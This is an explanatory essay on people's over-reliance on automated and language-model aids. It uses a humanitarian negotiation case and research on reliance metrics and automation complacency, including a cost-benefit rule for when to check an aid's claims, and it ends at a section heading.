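# Over-reliance on automated tools in high-stakes decisions, and how to preserve human judgement

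## How a negotiation is planned and where automated tools enter

Over-reliance on automation means following a tool's output when one's own judgement, or a worthwhile check, would have done better. People have long worried about this with autopilots and medical alarms, and with language models the concern now extends to nearly every job that involves reading documents and making decisions. Here, a planner is the professional who prepares a decision or negotiation and answers for it, and an aid is any automated tool that gives the planner information, analysis or a recommendation. Reliance is letting the aid's output determine what one concludes or does. Trust is an attitude, and a planner can trust an aid without ever acting on its output.

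Negotiation is a useful setting for studying over-reliance on automated tools because planners usually use the tools only to prepare. They can rely on a tool for all of their preparation, but must then explain the offer to another person face to face and answer for the deal.

### The camp

In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) tested how AI assistance changes such preparation, using a training case they wrote with a negotiator who had more than ten years of frontline experience. In the case, Food Without Borders, a fictitious international relief organisation, wants to bring urgently needed food to a refugee camp in a country called Alpha. The Camp Commander, a member of the local militia, uses the camp administration and its guards to control access.

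Both sides want the food to arrive quickly but disagree about nearly everything else. The organisation insists on assessing who is malnourished, choosing the recipients and running the distribution itself, with civilian workers it has vetted independently. It forbids any transfer of resources to people linked to the militia. The Commander wants distribution to start at once from the existing registration lists, with his guards in charge and the organisation's staff under escort in restricted areas. He also wants food rations for militia members and their families as compensation.

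A planner has to find all this in fifteen documents, which come to just under 7,000 words. They include minutes of two conversations between the Commander and the organisation's field officer, a WhatsApp message from the same officer, an encrypted note from a local contact, a message from the refugees' committee, a petition from the neighbouring community, a question-and-answer sheet on the donor's compliance rules and a local news excerpt. Some are direct records and others are claims by people with something to gain. They do not all agree, and the planner has to decide which to believe without guidance. Two frontline negotiators who worked through the same papers found seven issues for a deal to address, from camp security and the choice of workers to pressure from the host community, and listed 29 possible proposals across them.

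### The planning tools

The case draws on a practitioners' handbook, the *Field Manual on Frontline Humanitarian Negotiation*. The Red Cross, the World Food Programme and three other organisations founded its publisher, the Centre of Competence on Humanitarian Negotiation (CCHN), in 2016. CCHN (2019) based the first version on interviews with over 120 field practitioners, and more than a thousand others contributed to the second, so the manual's tools largely codify what experienced negotiators already do.

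The Iceberg is a method for working out the reasons behind the other side's demands. The planner asks what the counterpart wants, then how they reasoned their way to that position, then why they hold it, including the values, fears or loyalties behind it. In CCHN's own version of the camp case, the Commander's position is clear. His reasoning is that the guards do work beyond their security duties and have earned pay like any other day labourers, and that cash is hardly usable in the region. His underlying motive is probably to keep the guards' allegiance, and perhaps to satisfy the militia that supplies them. If that reading is right, the rations matter to him mainly as a means of looking after his men, and he might accept another arrangement that feeds their families. CCHN cautions that the analysis becomes more speculative the deeper it goes.

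Planners build their own side's Iceberg in the opposite direction. They already know what the organisation stands for, so they begin with its values (here, neutrality between armed groups and food according to need), work up to methods such as independent assessment, and set the opening position last. This gives them a reason for each demand, which is useful when the Commander starts to question their demands.

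In the Island of Agreements, the planner sorts every claim in the situation under four headings: facts that both sides accept, facts that one side contests, norms that both share, and norms on which they diverge. In the camp, both sides accept that people need food and that the Commander controls the entrance, and they share the norm that food should come fast. Whether the existing registration lists are good enough is at least partly a contested fact. The two sides' norms diverge on whether militia guards may take relief food as wages, and nutritional data will not settle that disagreement.

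Sorting disagreements into those over facts and those over norms tells the planner what kind of conversation to expect. When the disagreement is over facts, CCHN recommends starting from shared norms and bringing evidence. When it is over norms, as it mostly is here, CCHN recommends starting from agreed facts, such as where the hungry people are and how trucks could reach them, and raising the disputed norm only once the two sides are used to talking. The reasoning is that people who disagree usefully about a fact must already share a norm that makes the fact matter. For example, a commander who disputes the malnutrition figures implicitly accepts that malnutrition would be a reason to act. Likewise, people who disagree usefully about a norm must already share some facts.

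A red line marks what a party may not concede. The negotiator's superiors set it, usually from law or institutional policy, and the negotiator has no authority to move it. CCHN's example is the International Committee of the Red Cross's policy prohibiting military escorts, which is unlikely to change even if an escort could save many more lives in one particular place. The negotiator sets the bottom line, which sits above the red line. CCHN treats it as the point where further concessions bring less and risk more, so the negotiator should pause and consult headquarters. Ma and colleagues simplify it to a floor, the minimum outcome that the organisation must secure. Under either definition, the planner has to fix the bottom line before the meeting.

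CCHN works out the limits for a slightly different camp, where the militia that displaced the inhabitants within their own country now supplies the guards.

| | Food Without Borders | Camp authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal outcome | Rations go only to displaced people, according to nutritional need; the organisation picks its own labourers and pays them in cash | The guards run the distribution and receive rations as pay |
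| Bottom line | Rations go to displaced people whatever their individual need; the guards' needy relatives might be included | The organisation runs the distribution but hires the guards and pays them in rations |
| Red line | No rations as payment for labour and no direct aid to armed personnel | Losing all control of the distribution, with nothing left to share with the guards and their families |

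Comparing the two columns shows where a deal could lie. The guards help with the distribution, their families receive rations if they are short of food, and the organisation gets full access with a limited military presence. The Commander will have to consult his superiors if the organisation pushes for the guards to only observe, and the organisation's negotiator will have to consult headquarters if the Commander pushes for the families' rations to go through the guards. The boundaries are unclear even in this worked example. One page of the manual lists rations for the guards' relatives as something the organisation could consider at its bottom line, while the next puts them below that line, as a matter to refer upwards.

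### What professional judgement contributes

Filling in each box in the grids above takes professional judgement, which is the ability to weigh incomplete evidence in a particular case, reach a conclusion and give reasons for it.

Another of CCHN's examples shows how hard it can be to read a counterpart. A food convoy is waiting at the last checkpoint before a no man's land. A young corporal brings a jug of coffee and tells the convoy leader that the authorisation has come through. The officer in the guard post nods and waves the drivers on without a word. An intelligence officer tells the local drivers that he fears an attack in which staff may die. Then the convoy leader, who is drinking tea with the officer in charge, hears a detailed plan for safe passage over the radio. CCHN suggests judging such messages by how much authority the speaker has, how clear the message is, and whether it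 came through the expected channel at the expected time. This test helps, but the answers still depend on the place and the people, and CCHN notes that several aid workers have died because they misread a reply that seemed positive.

Planners also need judgement to assess doubtful reports. CCHN has them give each piece of information 0 to 3 points on each of four criteria: the standing of the source in the counterpart's eyes, the reliability of everyone who passed it on, its clarity, and whether an independent third party confirms it. A local group's report that community leaders put a camp's population at between 20,000 and 30,000 earns 3 points out of 12. A specialised relief organisation's nutritional survey, supported by a church charity and the agriculture ministry, earns 10. The difficulty lies in choosing the points. To score the encrypted note from the local contact in the Commander's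 camp, for example, a planner would have to know something about the contact.

Someone must then decide what to concede. CCHN describes a series of concessions on soldiers in the camp. In the first, some soldiers are present but stay out of sight during the distribution. In the second, they actively monitor it. In the third, the organisation accepts limited access under military escort and hands over its list of recipients beforehand. It could still distribute food at every step, but each concession weakens its claim to neutrality, and by the last it may be unable to verify that the food reaches those who need it most. CCHN's diagram sets the bottom line where the curve of rising risk crosses the curve of shrinking benefit. Planners do not have these curves in practice, because meals delivered and neutrality lost have no common unit. Someone who knows the organisation and the place must judge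 how much of one is worth how much of the other.

The planner must also defend the result. CCHN advises against opening with red lines or phrases like "non-negotiable". It recommends putting principles into words the other side can accept, such as describing impartiality as attending first to the people worst affected. Suppose the Commander asks why his men should work for nothing. The organisation can answer that rations used as wages may end up on sale to the displaced, which lets the sellers profit from hunger and gives them a motive to keep food from the people who need it. A planner who has thought this through can also handle the questions that follow. CCHN says that success depends largely on the individual negotiator's personal skills and sensitivity.

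### Where a tool can take over part of the work

Practitioners have already begun trying language-model tools for planning, according to *AI + Negotiation*, a project page from Harvard's DtAK lab, which has studied the subject since 2023. Ma and colleagues add that professionals increasingly use general-purpose chat programs to produce the analyses described above.

What such a tool replaces depends on the stage of the work. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 a division that many researchers still use. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose among options or act, and it can do each of these to a greater or lesser degree. In the camp case:

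- Gathering: a program searches the fifteen documents and highlights every passage that mentions the guards.
- Analysis: it fills in the Commander's Iceberg, or sorts the claims into agreed and contested facts.
- Choice: it recommends offering rations to the guards' families and refusing them to the guards.
- Action: it sends the Commander that offer.

The degree of automation matters as much as the stage at which it is used. A program that lists five possible packages with their risks leaves more of the choice to the planner than one that presents a single package, although both work at the third stage. Mistakes at early stages can also affect later ones. If the search misses the one message that reports trouble among the guards, the planner may choose badly even when the choice is left entirely to them.

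The designers of older aids mostly fixed each aid's place in this scheme in advance. An assistant, meaning an aid built on a language model that the planner uses by writing messages, has no fixed place. The planner can ask it to summarise the minutes, then explain the Commander's motives, then propose a deal, all in the same window and in quick succession. As Ma and colleagues point out, each message is a small decision about how to divide the thinking between person and machine. The planner can easily make that decision without noticing, since a request for a verdict takes about as much effort to type as a request for a summary.

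A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. To answer a message, it takes in the question, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied, assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training, much of it on people's ratings of answers, makes the results more helpful and more likely to follow instructions. Nothing in this procedure checks the finished sentence against the actual camp, so a false statement about this Commander that resembles what people generally write about militia commanders reads as well as a true one. Errors are therefore hardest to spot where a case departs from the usual pattern. Suppose a single line in the field officer's message hinted that the Commander was afraid of his own guards. An assistant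 might well build its analysis around that line. It might also give the more ordinary account, in which he wants recognition and control, and the planner could not tell from the prose which account fit the case. Ma and colleagues instructed their assistant to answer from the case documents, to separate direct records from rumours and to say when the documents did not support an answer. Such instructions make a well-grounded reply more likely, as does using an assistant that searches and cites its sources. But a planner who wants to know whether a given sentence is based on the minutes or on a guess still has to check the minutes.

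## Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

A planner who cannot check every sentence of an automated aid's output against the minutes has to choose which ones to act on. The planner's trust in the aid only roughly predicts how they will use that output.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and noted that people may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, while others have to use a system they distrust. A planner who thinks little of the assistant may still paste its list of issues into the brief the night before the meeting. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers on a scale of trust and intended reliance with how often they followed the AI's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the scale accounted for only about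 18% of the variation in behaviour. An organisation that surveys its planners' attitudes to AI therefore learns only a little about how much they rely on it.

Most researchers define good and bad reliance by asking whether the aid was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Planner follows the aid | Planner does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
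| Aid is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose the assistant tells the planner that the donor's rules forbid rations for the guards' relatives. If the assistant is right and the planner decides not to offer the rations, the reliance is appropriate. If the assistant is wrong and the planner decides not to offer them, that is over-reliance. If the assistant is right and the planner offers them anyway, that is under-reliance.

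### Two measures and a hundred judgements

The grid leaves out what the planner would have concluded alone. If the planner already believed that the rules forbade the rations, the assistant's answer may have changed nothing. Most experimenters therefore have participants answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise; 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did this.

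Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this sequence to define two measures. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person held firm, out of those where the person was right at first and the aid was wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the aid was right. Both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal.

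In a hypothetical example, a planner makes 100 yes-or-no judgements that someone can later check against the documents. The planner and an automated aid are both right on 60, only the planner is right on 10, only the aid on 25, and neither on 5. Working alone, the planner would score 70 and the aid 85.

| Planner's behaviour | Holds firm when only the planner is right | Switches when only the aid is right | Correct out of 100 |
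|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the aid | 10 of 10 | 0 of 25 | 70 |
| Always follows the aid | 0 of 10 | 25 of 25 | 85 |
| Follows it selectively | 4 of 10 | 22 of 25 | 86 |
| Sorts perfectly | 10 of 10 | 25 of 25 | 95 |

The selective planner scores 0.40 on the first measure and 0.88 on the second. They make nine fewer correct decisions than they would if they perfectly sorted right advice from wrong, because they gave up six right answers for wrong advice and rejected right advice three times.

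All that selectivity gains a single point over always following. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes a similar point about experiments in general: where the AI is much better than the people, following it blindly is likely to score about as well as evaluating its answers. A good joint score therefore doesn't show that anyone exercised judgement. (Whether people with aids usually beat the better of the two is a separate question.)

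Combining the two measures into one score can hide a bad trade-off. In the example, the aid is right in 25 of the 35 disputes, so making the planner more compliant will tend to raise the total. A planner who went from rejecting wrong advice 4 times and accepting right advice 22 times to rejecting 2 and accepting 25 would score 87, one more than before, while resisting wrong advice half as often.

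Explanations may not help people reject wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched to right advice more often when the explanation included examples than when it only listed the features behind the answer. People shown examples also resisted wrong advice less often than people shown no explanation. The size of both effects was uncertain, with intervals running from about 1% or less to 25% or more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

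The measures also leave out how good the planner's own judgement is. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two imaginary people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, so they rely on it equally well. But alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%.

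Researchers also haven't agreed on what to call the remaining cases. If the person and the aid are both wrong and the person's answer stays wrong, the older scheme in Raees and Papangelis's review classes this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' scheme leaves it unclassified. Under the older scheme, the selective planner over-relies 11 times instead of 6, although they would have been wrong without the aid in 5 of those 11 cases.

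### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, pointed out a contradiction in the usual definitions. Take another planner, who faces the same 100 judgements. They keep their answer in 1 of the 10 cases where only they were right at first, and switch in 20 of the 25 where only the aid was right. They score 81. Nine of their avoidable errors come from accepting wrong advice and five from rejecting right advice, so by the usual definitions their main problem is over-reliance. Yet they would have scored 85 by following the aid every time, which suggests that they relied on it too little.

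Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the aid from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that the person follows the aid when the two disagree. They compare this with the reliance level of a rational decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, and who knows how reliable the person and the aid each tend to be. A person who follows the aid more often than this decision-maker over-relies on it, and one who follows it less often under-relies.

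The selective planner with 86 follows the aid in 28 of the 35 disputes, or 80%. How to interpret that rate depends on what can be learned from the documents.

Suppose first that a careful reader could always tell from the documents who was right. The rational decision-maker would then follow the aid 25 times (71%) and score 95. The planner follows it 28 times and so over-relies. The aid must be wrong in at least three of those 28 cases, which limits the planner's score to 92. Three of the planner's nine lost points therefore come from following the aid too often, and the other six come from following it in the wrong cases.

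Now suppose that nothing in the documents helps to settle a dispute. The rational decision-maker would follow the aid all 35 times, since it is right in 25 of them, so the same planner now under-relies. Someone who followed it in 28 disputes picked at random would average 82, three points worse than always following it. Real planning lies between these extremes, so it is hard to tell from a planner's behaviour alone whether they rely on the aid too much.

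The remedy depends on the type of error. Guo and colleagues suggest that a person who misjudges the aid's accuracy may only need to see its record on past cases. Someone who knows the record but follows the aid in the wrong cases may need better information about each case, or more reason to look at it closely.

### What agreement rates miss

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the aid's. Eight of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported it. Raees and Papangelis object that it doesn't show whether the person was right to agree or whether the advice had any effect. In the example, a planner who never opened the aid would agree with it on 65 of the 100 judgements, the 60 that both get right and the 5 that both get wrong.

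*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this matters with data from four medical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Most of the AI aids were simulated, with a preset accuracy. The last column gives the odds that a clinician kept a wrong answer against correct advice, divided by the odds that they corrected it, so a figure above 1 points to under-reliance.

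| Task | Clinicians | Aid's accuracy | Final answers matching the aid | Answers changed to match the aid | Keeping a wrong answer against correcting it (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 71% | 3% | 6.94 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 79% | 10% | 0.96 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 78% | 72% | 19% | 0.20 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 81% | 7% | 1.90 |

The radiologists reading knee scans agreed with the aid 71% of the time and changed their answer to match it in only 3% of cases. They were 79% accurate before they saw its answers. Two readers who each get about 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on roughly 67% of them. Nearly all of the agreement therefore existed before the aid could influence the radiologists.

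The agreement rate also obscured differences between groups. In the heart study, novices who saw the aid's diagnosis ended up agreeing with it 82% of the time and experts 72%, but novices had changed their answer to match it in 25% of cases and experts in 6%.

Under-reliance was the bigger failing in the MRI and endoscopy studies. In all four studies, clinicians who were right at first usually stayed right when the aid was wrong. This is some evidence that professionals don't defer to machines by default, but every clinician had committed to an answer before seeing the aid's. The finding may not apply to a planner who opens the assistant before reading the documents, and so has no earlier answer to stick to.

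Campagner and colleagues' own combined measure can make reliance look worse than it is. They report appropriate reliance of 28% for the MRI study and between 46% and 52% for the others. Their formula counts a case where clinician and aid were both right only if the clinician's confidence rose afterwards, and a case where both stayed wrong only if it fell. Under that rule, the perfect sorter in the 100-judgement example would score 35% if the aid's agreement never changed the sorter's confidence. The share of changed answers and the odds ratios are safer to interpret.

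A measure taken at a single moment cannot show whether a person can still do the work alone. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people at intervals with the aid switched off, but so far they have tried this only in a computer simulation.

### Judging the outcome and judging the policy

All the counts so far are based on whether the answer turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and argue that it is a poor standard for a single decision. A patient who consults the best doctor in the world has made a sensible choice, even if bad luck leads to a poor result. Similarly, suppose an AI gives the same favourable recommendation for two loan applications with identical details, and the bank follows it both times. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome standard, the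 bank was right to rely on the AI for the first loan and wrong for the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

Their alternative is strategy-graded reliance, in which reliance is judged by whether the person had good reason to expect the aid to do better than they would. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an uncertain person should follow the AI, and doing so is not a mistake even in the one case in 100,000 when the AI is wrong. The grade should apply to the person's policy for handling cases of that kind.

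A planner who considers only past accuracy is left with a blanket rule, which can never do better than the planner or the assistant alone, whichever is better. A planner who also looks at the case itself can make exceptions. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which experienced photographers override in snow because they know it errs there. In the camp, a line suggesting that the Commander fears his own guards would be a similar sign that the assistant might be wrong. A planner who saw that line and still accepted the assistant's standard account of the Commander's motives would be over-relying, even if that account later proved correct.

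A planner can also reject the aid for a bad reason and happen to be right. Suppose they dismiss the assistant's reading of a donor rule because its tone annoys them, and the reading turns out to be wrong. Under Schemmer and colleagues' measure, this would count as correctly holding firm, though the same irritation would have led the planner to reject good readings too. In the 100-judgement example, a planner who settled every dispute by tossing a coin would hold firm in 5 of the 10 on average, more often than the selective planner did. They would also miss half of the 25 good corrections and average 77.5 overall. The coin-tossing could be detected over a long enough run of outcomes, but not from a single one.

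Over-reliance is therefore best defined as following an aid in the kind of case where the planner's own judgement or a worthwhile check would do better, given what the planner could have known. A check is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort it takes, so a planner can over-rely on a very accurate aid if an error would be grave and checking the relevant page of the minutes would take only a minute.

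This standard is harder to apply than the outcome standard because it requires estimates of how reliable the planner and the aid are on this sort of question. Fok and Weld concede that people who get those estimates wrong may do badly even when they follow the policy. Few planners have any record of how often an assistant is right about militia commanders. The best way to build one is to track outcomes over many comparable cases, so outcome measures are still useful even though they cannot show whether reliance was appropriate in a single case.

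### Questions with no checkable answer

Many planning decisions never produce an outcome that can be counted as right or wrong. Suppose the assistant recommends offering rations to the guards' families. If the Commander accepts, nobody learns whether he would have settled for less, and if he refuses, nobody learns whether a different offer would have worked. Even if people knew both, they could disagree about whether the access was worth the damage to the organisation's neutrality. Drawing on research on group decisions, Fok and Weld distinguish tasks with a demonstrably correct answer, such as mathematical puzzles, from evaluative tasks, which have none. Deciding whether to make a concession is largely an evaluative task.

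Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested measures of reliance on tasks with a fixed right answer, where people accept or reject the advice, and that generated text often has no such answer. Twenty of the 22 studies they reviewed used lay participants. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, and that AI advice can influence moral judgements even when it is inconsistent.

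Part of the recommendation can still be checked because it rests on claims about whether, in the minuted conversations, the Commander asked for rations for the families, and whether the donor would permit them. The planner can look these claims up, and over-reliance on them means the same as it does anywhere else. For the weighing of access against neutrality, we can assess only how the planner reached the conclusion: whether they compared the offer with other packages, can say what would change their mind, and can defend the offer without going back to the assistant.

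Following the assistant on such a question isn't over-reliance in itself. A new planner might do well to take its suggestion to consult headquarters first. The risk of over-reliance is greatest when the assistant recommends what the planner already wanted, because people may scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes. A planner who already favoured feeding the families could accept the recommendation without noticing its assumption that the guards would not resell the food.

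## Automation complacency: when people stop checking

People who use an aid that is usually right tend to check it less over time. Automation complacency means checking an aid less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The planner who already favoured feeding the guards' families stopped checking because the assistant agreed with them. People with no view about the answer also stop, because the aid has given no trouble so far and they have other work to do. Psychologists and engineers described the pattern in chemical plants and cockpits decades before language models existed, and much of the controlled evidence still comes from those settings.

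### What automation leaves for people to do

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them from the system, then leave them the tasks that could not be automated. In practice, operators have to watch the automatic controls and take over when the controls fail, and automation makes them worse at both.

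Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. An operator who has only watched the controls for a long time may have become inexperienced again. He also needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because something is usually wrong with the plant when he has to step in.

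An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They formed predictions and half-made decisions about what the plant would do next, which are more useful in a crisis than a list of current readings. An operator who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has not had this preparation and must act on minimal information until he has had time to look around.

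A planner who lets an assistant prepare the whole camp negotiation would be in a similar position. They would arrive with a complete Iceberg and a list of packages, but without the hours of reading needed to use that list. If the Commander then refers to something he told the field officer in their second conversation, the planner has a few seconds to decide whether he is telling the truth. Bainbridge speculated that a computer display that is effortless to read may teach the operator little about the plant, because people remember information better when they have had to work out its meaning. The same concern applies to a good summary.

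Bainbridge thought that people could not do a job that consisted only of watching the controls. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can watch a source effectively for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, people can tick a box on a planning form that says "I have checked the assistant's output" without paying attention to the output.

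The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator, but then asked the operator to confirm its decisions. He can't follow its calculations as fast as they happen, so he can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. It is unclear why his judgement should be good enough to approve a decision if it wasn't good enough to make it.

This applies only partly to planners. The minutes of a conversation do not change while somebody reads them, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. But she also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. Language models usually fail without obvious signs, and a planner gets no warning when the assistant invents a motive for the Commander.

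Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She based the paper's argument on other people's studies of process control and aviation, and ran no experiment to test it.

### Forty people in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

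The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with varying reliability.

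The researchers also tested people who only had to monitor the systems, with no steering or fuel management to do. These participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So the failures were easy enough to see for anyone who was looking, but people had trouble detecting them when other tasks competed for their attention.

This result seems to contradict Bainbridge's claim that people can't monitor for long, but the sessions lasted only about half an hour, the limit she cited. Simulations also have to include enough failures for researchers to count, while an operator in a real plant may go months without one.

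The effect of constancy is more surprising than that of workload. The constant condition included a routine that performed badly throughout as well as one that performed well, so steadiness itself seems to matter. This is probably because people settle on a way of dividing their attention and get no prompt to revise it unless the routine becomes noticeably worse from time to time.

An assistant's reliability also varies a great deal, but its prose reads the same whether it is copying a date or guessing at a motive, so it may feel to the planner like the constant routine. Checking is also more work for the planner than for the simulator participants, who only had to look at the right part of the screen. The planner has to open a document and read it, which is easier to put off.

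### Where the attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency in 2010 and explained it as a matter of attention. In their account, when someone has several tasks at once and an aid handles one of them, their attention moves to the manual tasks, which need constant input. This is reasonable at first, since the aid is meant to free people for other work.

The person then looks at the raw information less often, or looks without taking it in, and gradually loses track of what the aid is doing. While the aid is right, not checking has no consequences, which reinforces the habit, so the person checks even less. If the aid makes a mistake, the person misses it because they haven't taken in the information that would have revealed it. If they do notice a mistake, they check more for a while.

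In the camp case, the planner has staff to brief, trucks to book and a report to write for headquarters. On Monday, they check the assistant's summary of the minutes against the minutes and find no errors. On Tuesday, they check two claims out of ten, and both are correct. By Thursday, without deciding to stop checking, they read the assistant's summary of the message from the refugees' committee and don't open the message itself. The summary leaves out a sentence about guards selling food.

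The account fits the simulator results well. When monitoring was the only task, nothing drew attention away from it, and when reliability varied, changes in the routine's performance drew attention back. The account allows for differences between people and between systems, since some people trust machines more readily and some aids fail more often. Parasuraman and Manzey also attributed the acceptance of wrong advice partly to the same process.

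They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. That makes sense if the cause is attention, because an experienced negotiator is better at interpreting an odd phrase in a message, but only after reading the message. Practice with a dependable aid may even make things worse, because it mostly teaches people that the aid is dependable. Practice in which trainers deliberately make the aid fail is different. If attention is the cause, a manager who tells planners to be careful is also unlikely to achieve much, because the instruction does nothing about the trucks and the report.

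Workload doesn't always have this effect. Bainbridge quoted H. W. Sinaiko's observation that people let the computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light, but often overrode it when loads were heavy. Busy people may well take back the decisions they care about while they stop watching the ones they have left to the machine, and the simulator experiments measured only the watching.

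### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove that someone checked too little, an objection that applies to most research on complacency. A person with several things to watch should look most often at the ones that fail often or whose failure would do the most harm. Even someone who did this perfectly would sometimes be looking elsewhere when a rare failure happened. To call a person complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should ideally have looked, and then show that they looked less often.

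Other studies support the idea that the effort of checking can outweigh its benefit. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid because the operators made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload. She also cites Johannsen and Rouse, who found that pilots planned in more depth during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, apparently because it left them free to think. But in abnormal weather and similar conditions, pilots reported less planning with the autopilot on.

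The objection also applies to the simulator experiments, because the participants who missed failures were also steering an aircraft. But it doesn't explain as easily why constant reliability led to worse monitoring than varying reliability. An ideal monitor would check a routine that is always poor more often than one that is poor half the time, but the people with constant routines, some of which were always poor, did worse as a group. Detection scores can't fully settle the question, because they record what people missed but not how often they looked.

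For a single claim made by an aid, there is a simple version of the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss if the error goes through, and *c* the cost of the check. The check prevents a loss only if the claim is wrong and the check finds the error, so its expected saving is *p* × *d* × *L*. The planner should check when

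*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the assistant gets 2% of its claims wrong, and a check takes half an hour and finds 80% of errors. A wrong meeting date would mean an hour of waiting. A misreported red line could lead the planner to offer something the organisation cannot deliver, and repairing the damage might take 200 hours of staff time.

| Claim | Loss if wrong | Expected saving from checking | Cost of checking | Check? |
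|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the meeting | 1 hour | 0.02 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.016 hours (about a minute) | 0.5 hours | No |
| Red line on paying guards in rations | 200 hours | 0.02 × 0.8 × 200 = 3.2 hours | 0.5 hours | Yes |

A planner who never checks meeting dates is therefore not complacent, even if one date turns out to be wrong. With these numbers, the check is worthwhile for any claim whose error would waste more than about 31 hours. Checking the red line makes sense unless the assistant is wrong less than once in 320 such claims, so the exact error rate hardly matters.

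Planners rarely know *p*, and their own experience is a weaker guide to it than it feels. If a planner has thoroughly checked 50 claims and found no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 320 would take about 960 checked claims of similar difficulty with no errors, and nobody preparing a camp negotiation has a record that long. A good week with an assistant is a reason to stop checking dates, but it is almost no help in deciding whether to check red lines.

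The rule can also mislead a planner who applies it to one claim at a time. Suppose the assistant's summary of the meeting minutes contains twenty claims, and an error in any of them would waste two hours. The expected saving from checking one claim is about two minutes, too little to justify spending half an hour reading the original. But that half hour is enough to check all twenty claims, for a combined expected saving of 0.64 hours. A planner who decides claim by claim will therefore check too little.

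Reading the minutes also has a benefit that *p* × *d* × *L* leaves out. Even if every claim in the summary is correct, reading the minutes gives the planner the feel for the situation that Bainbridge's operators came in early to get. Counting this benefit would strengthen the case for checking.

Hours of staff time don't measure some of the losses well. If a bad concession lets the militia divert food, people in the camp go hungry, while the planner who skipped the check saves half an hour. A planner who considers only the consequences for themselves will check less than the organisation would want, and the organisation may check less than the refugees would want. A researcher's judgement that someone checked too little therefore depends on whose losses the researcher counted.

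### Why a better aid may not give better results

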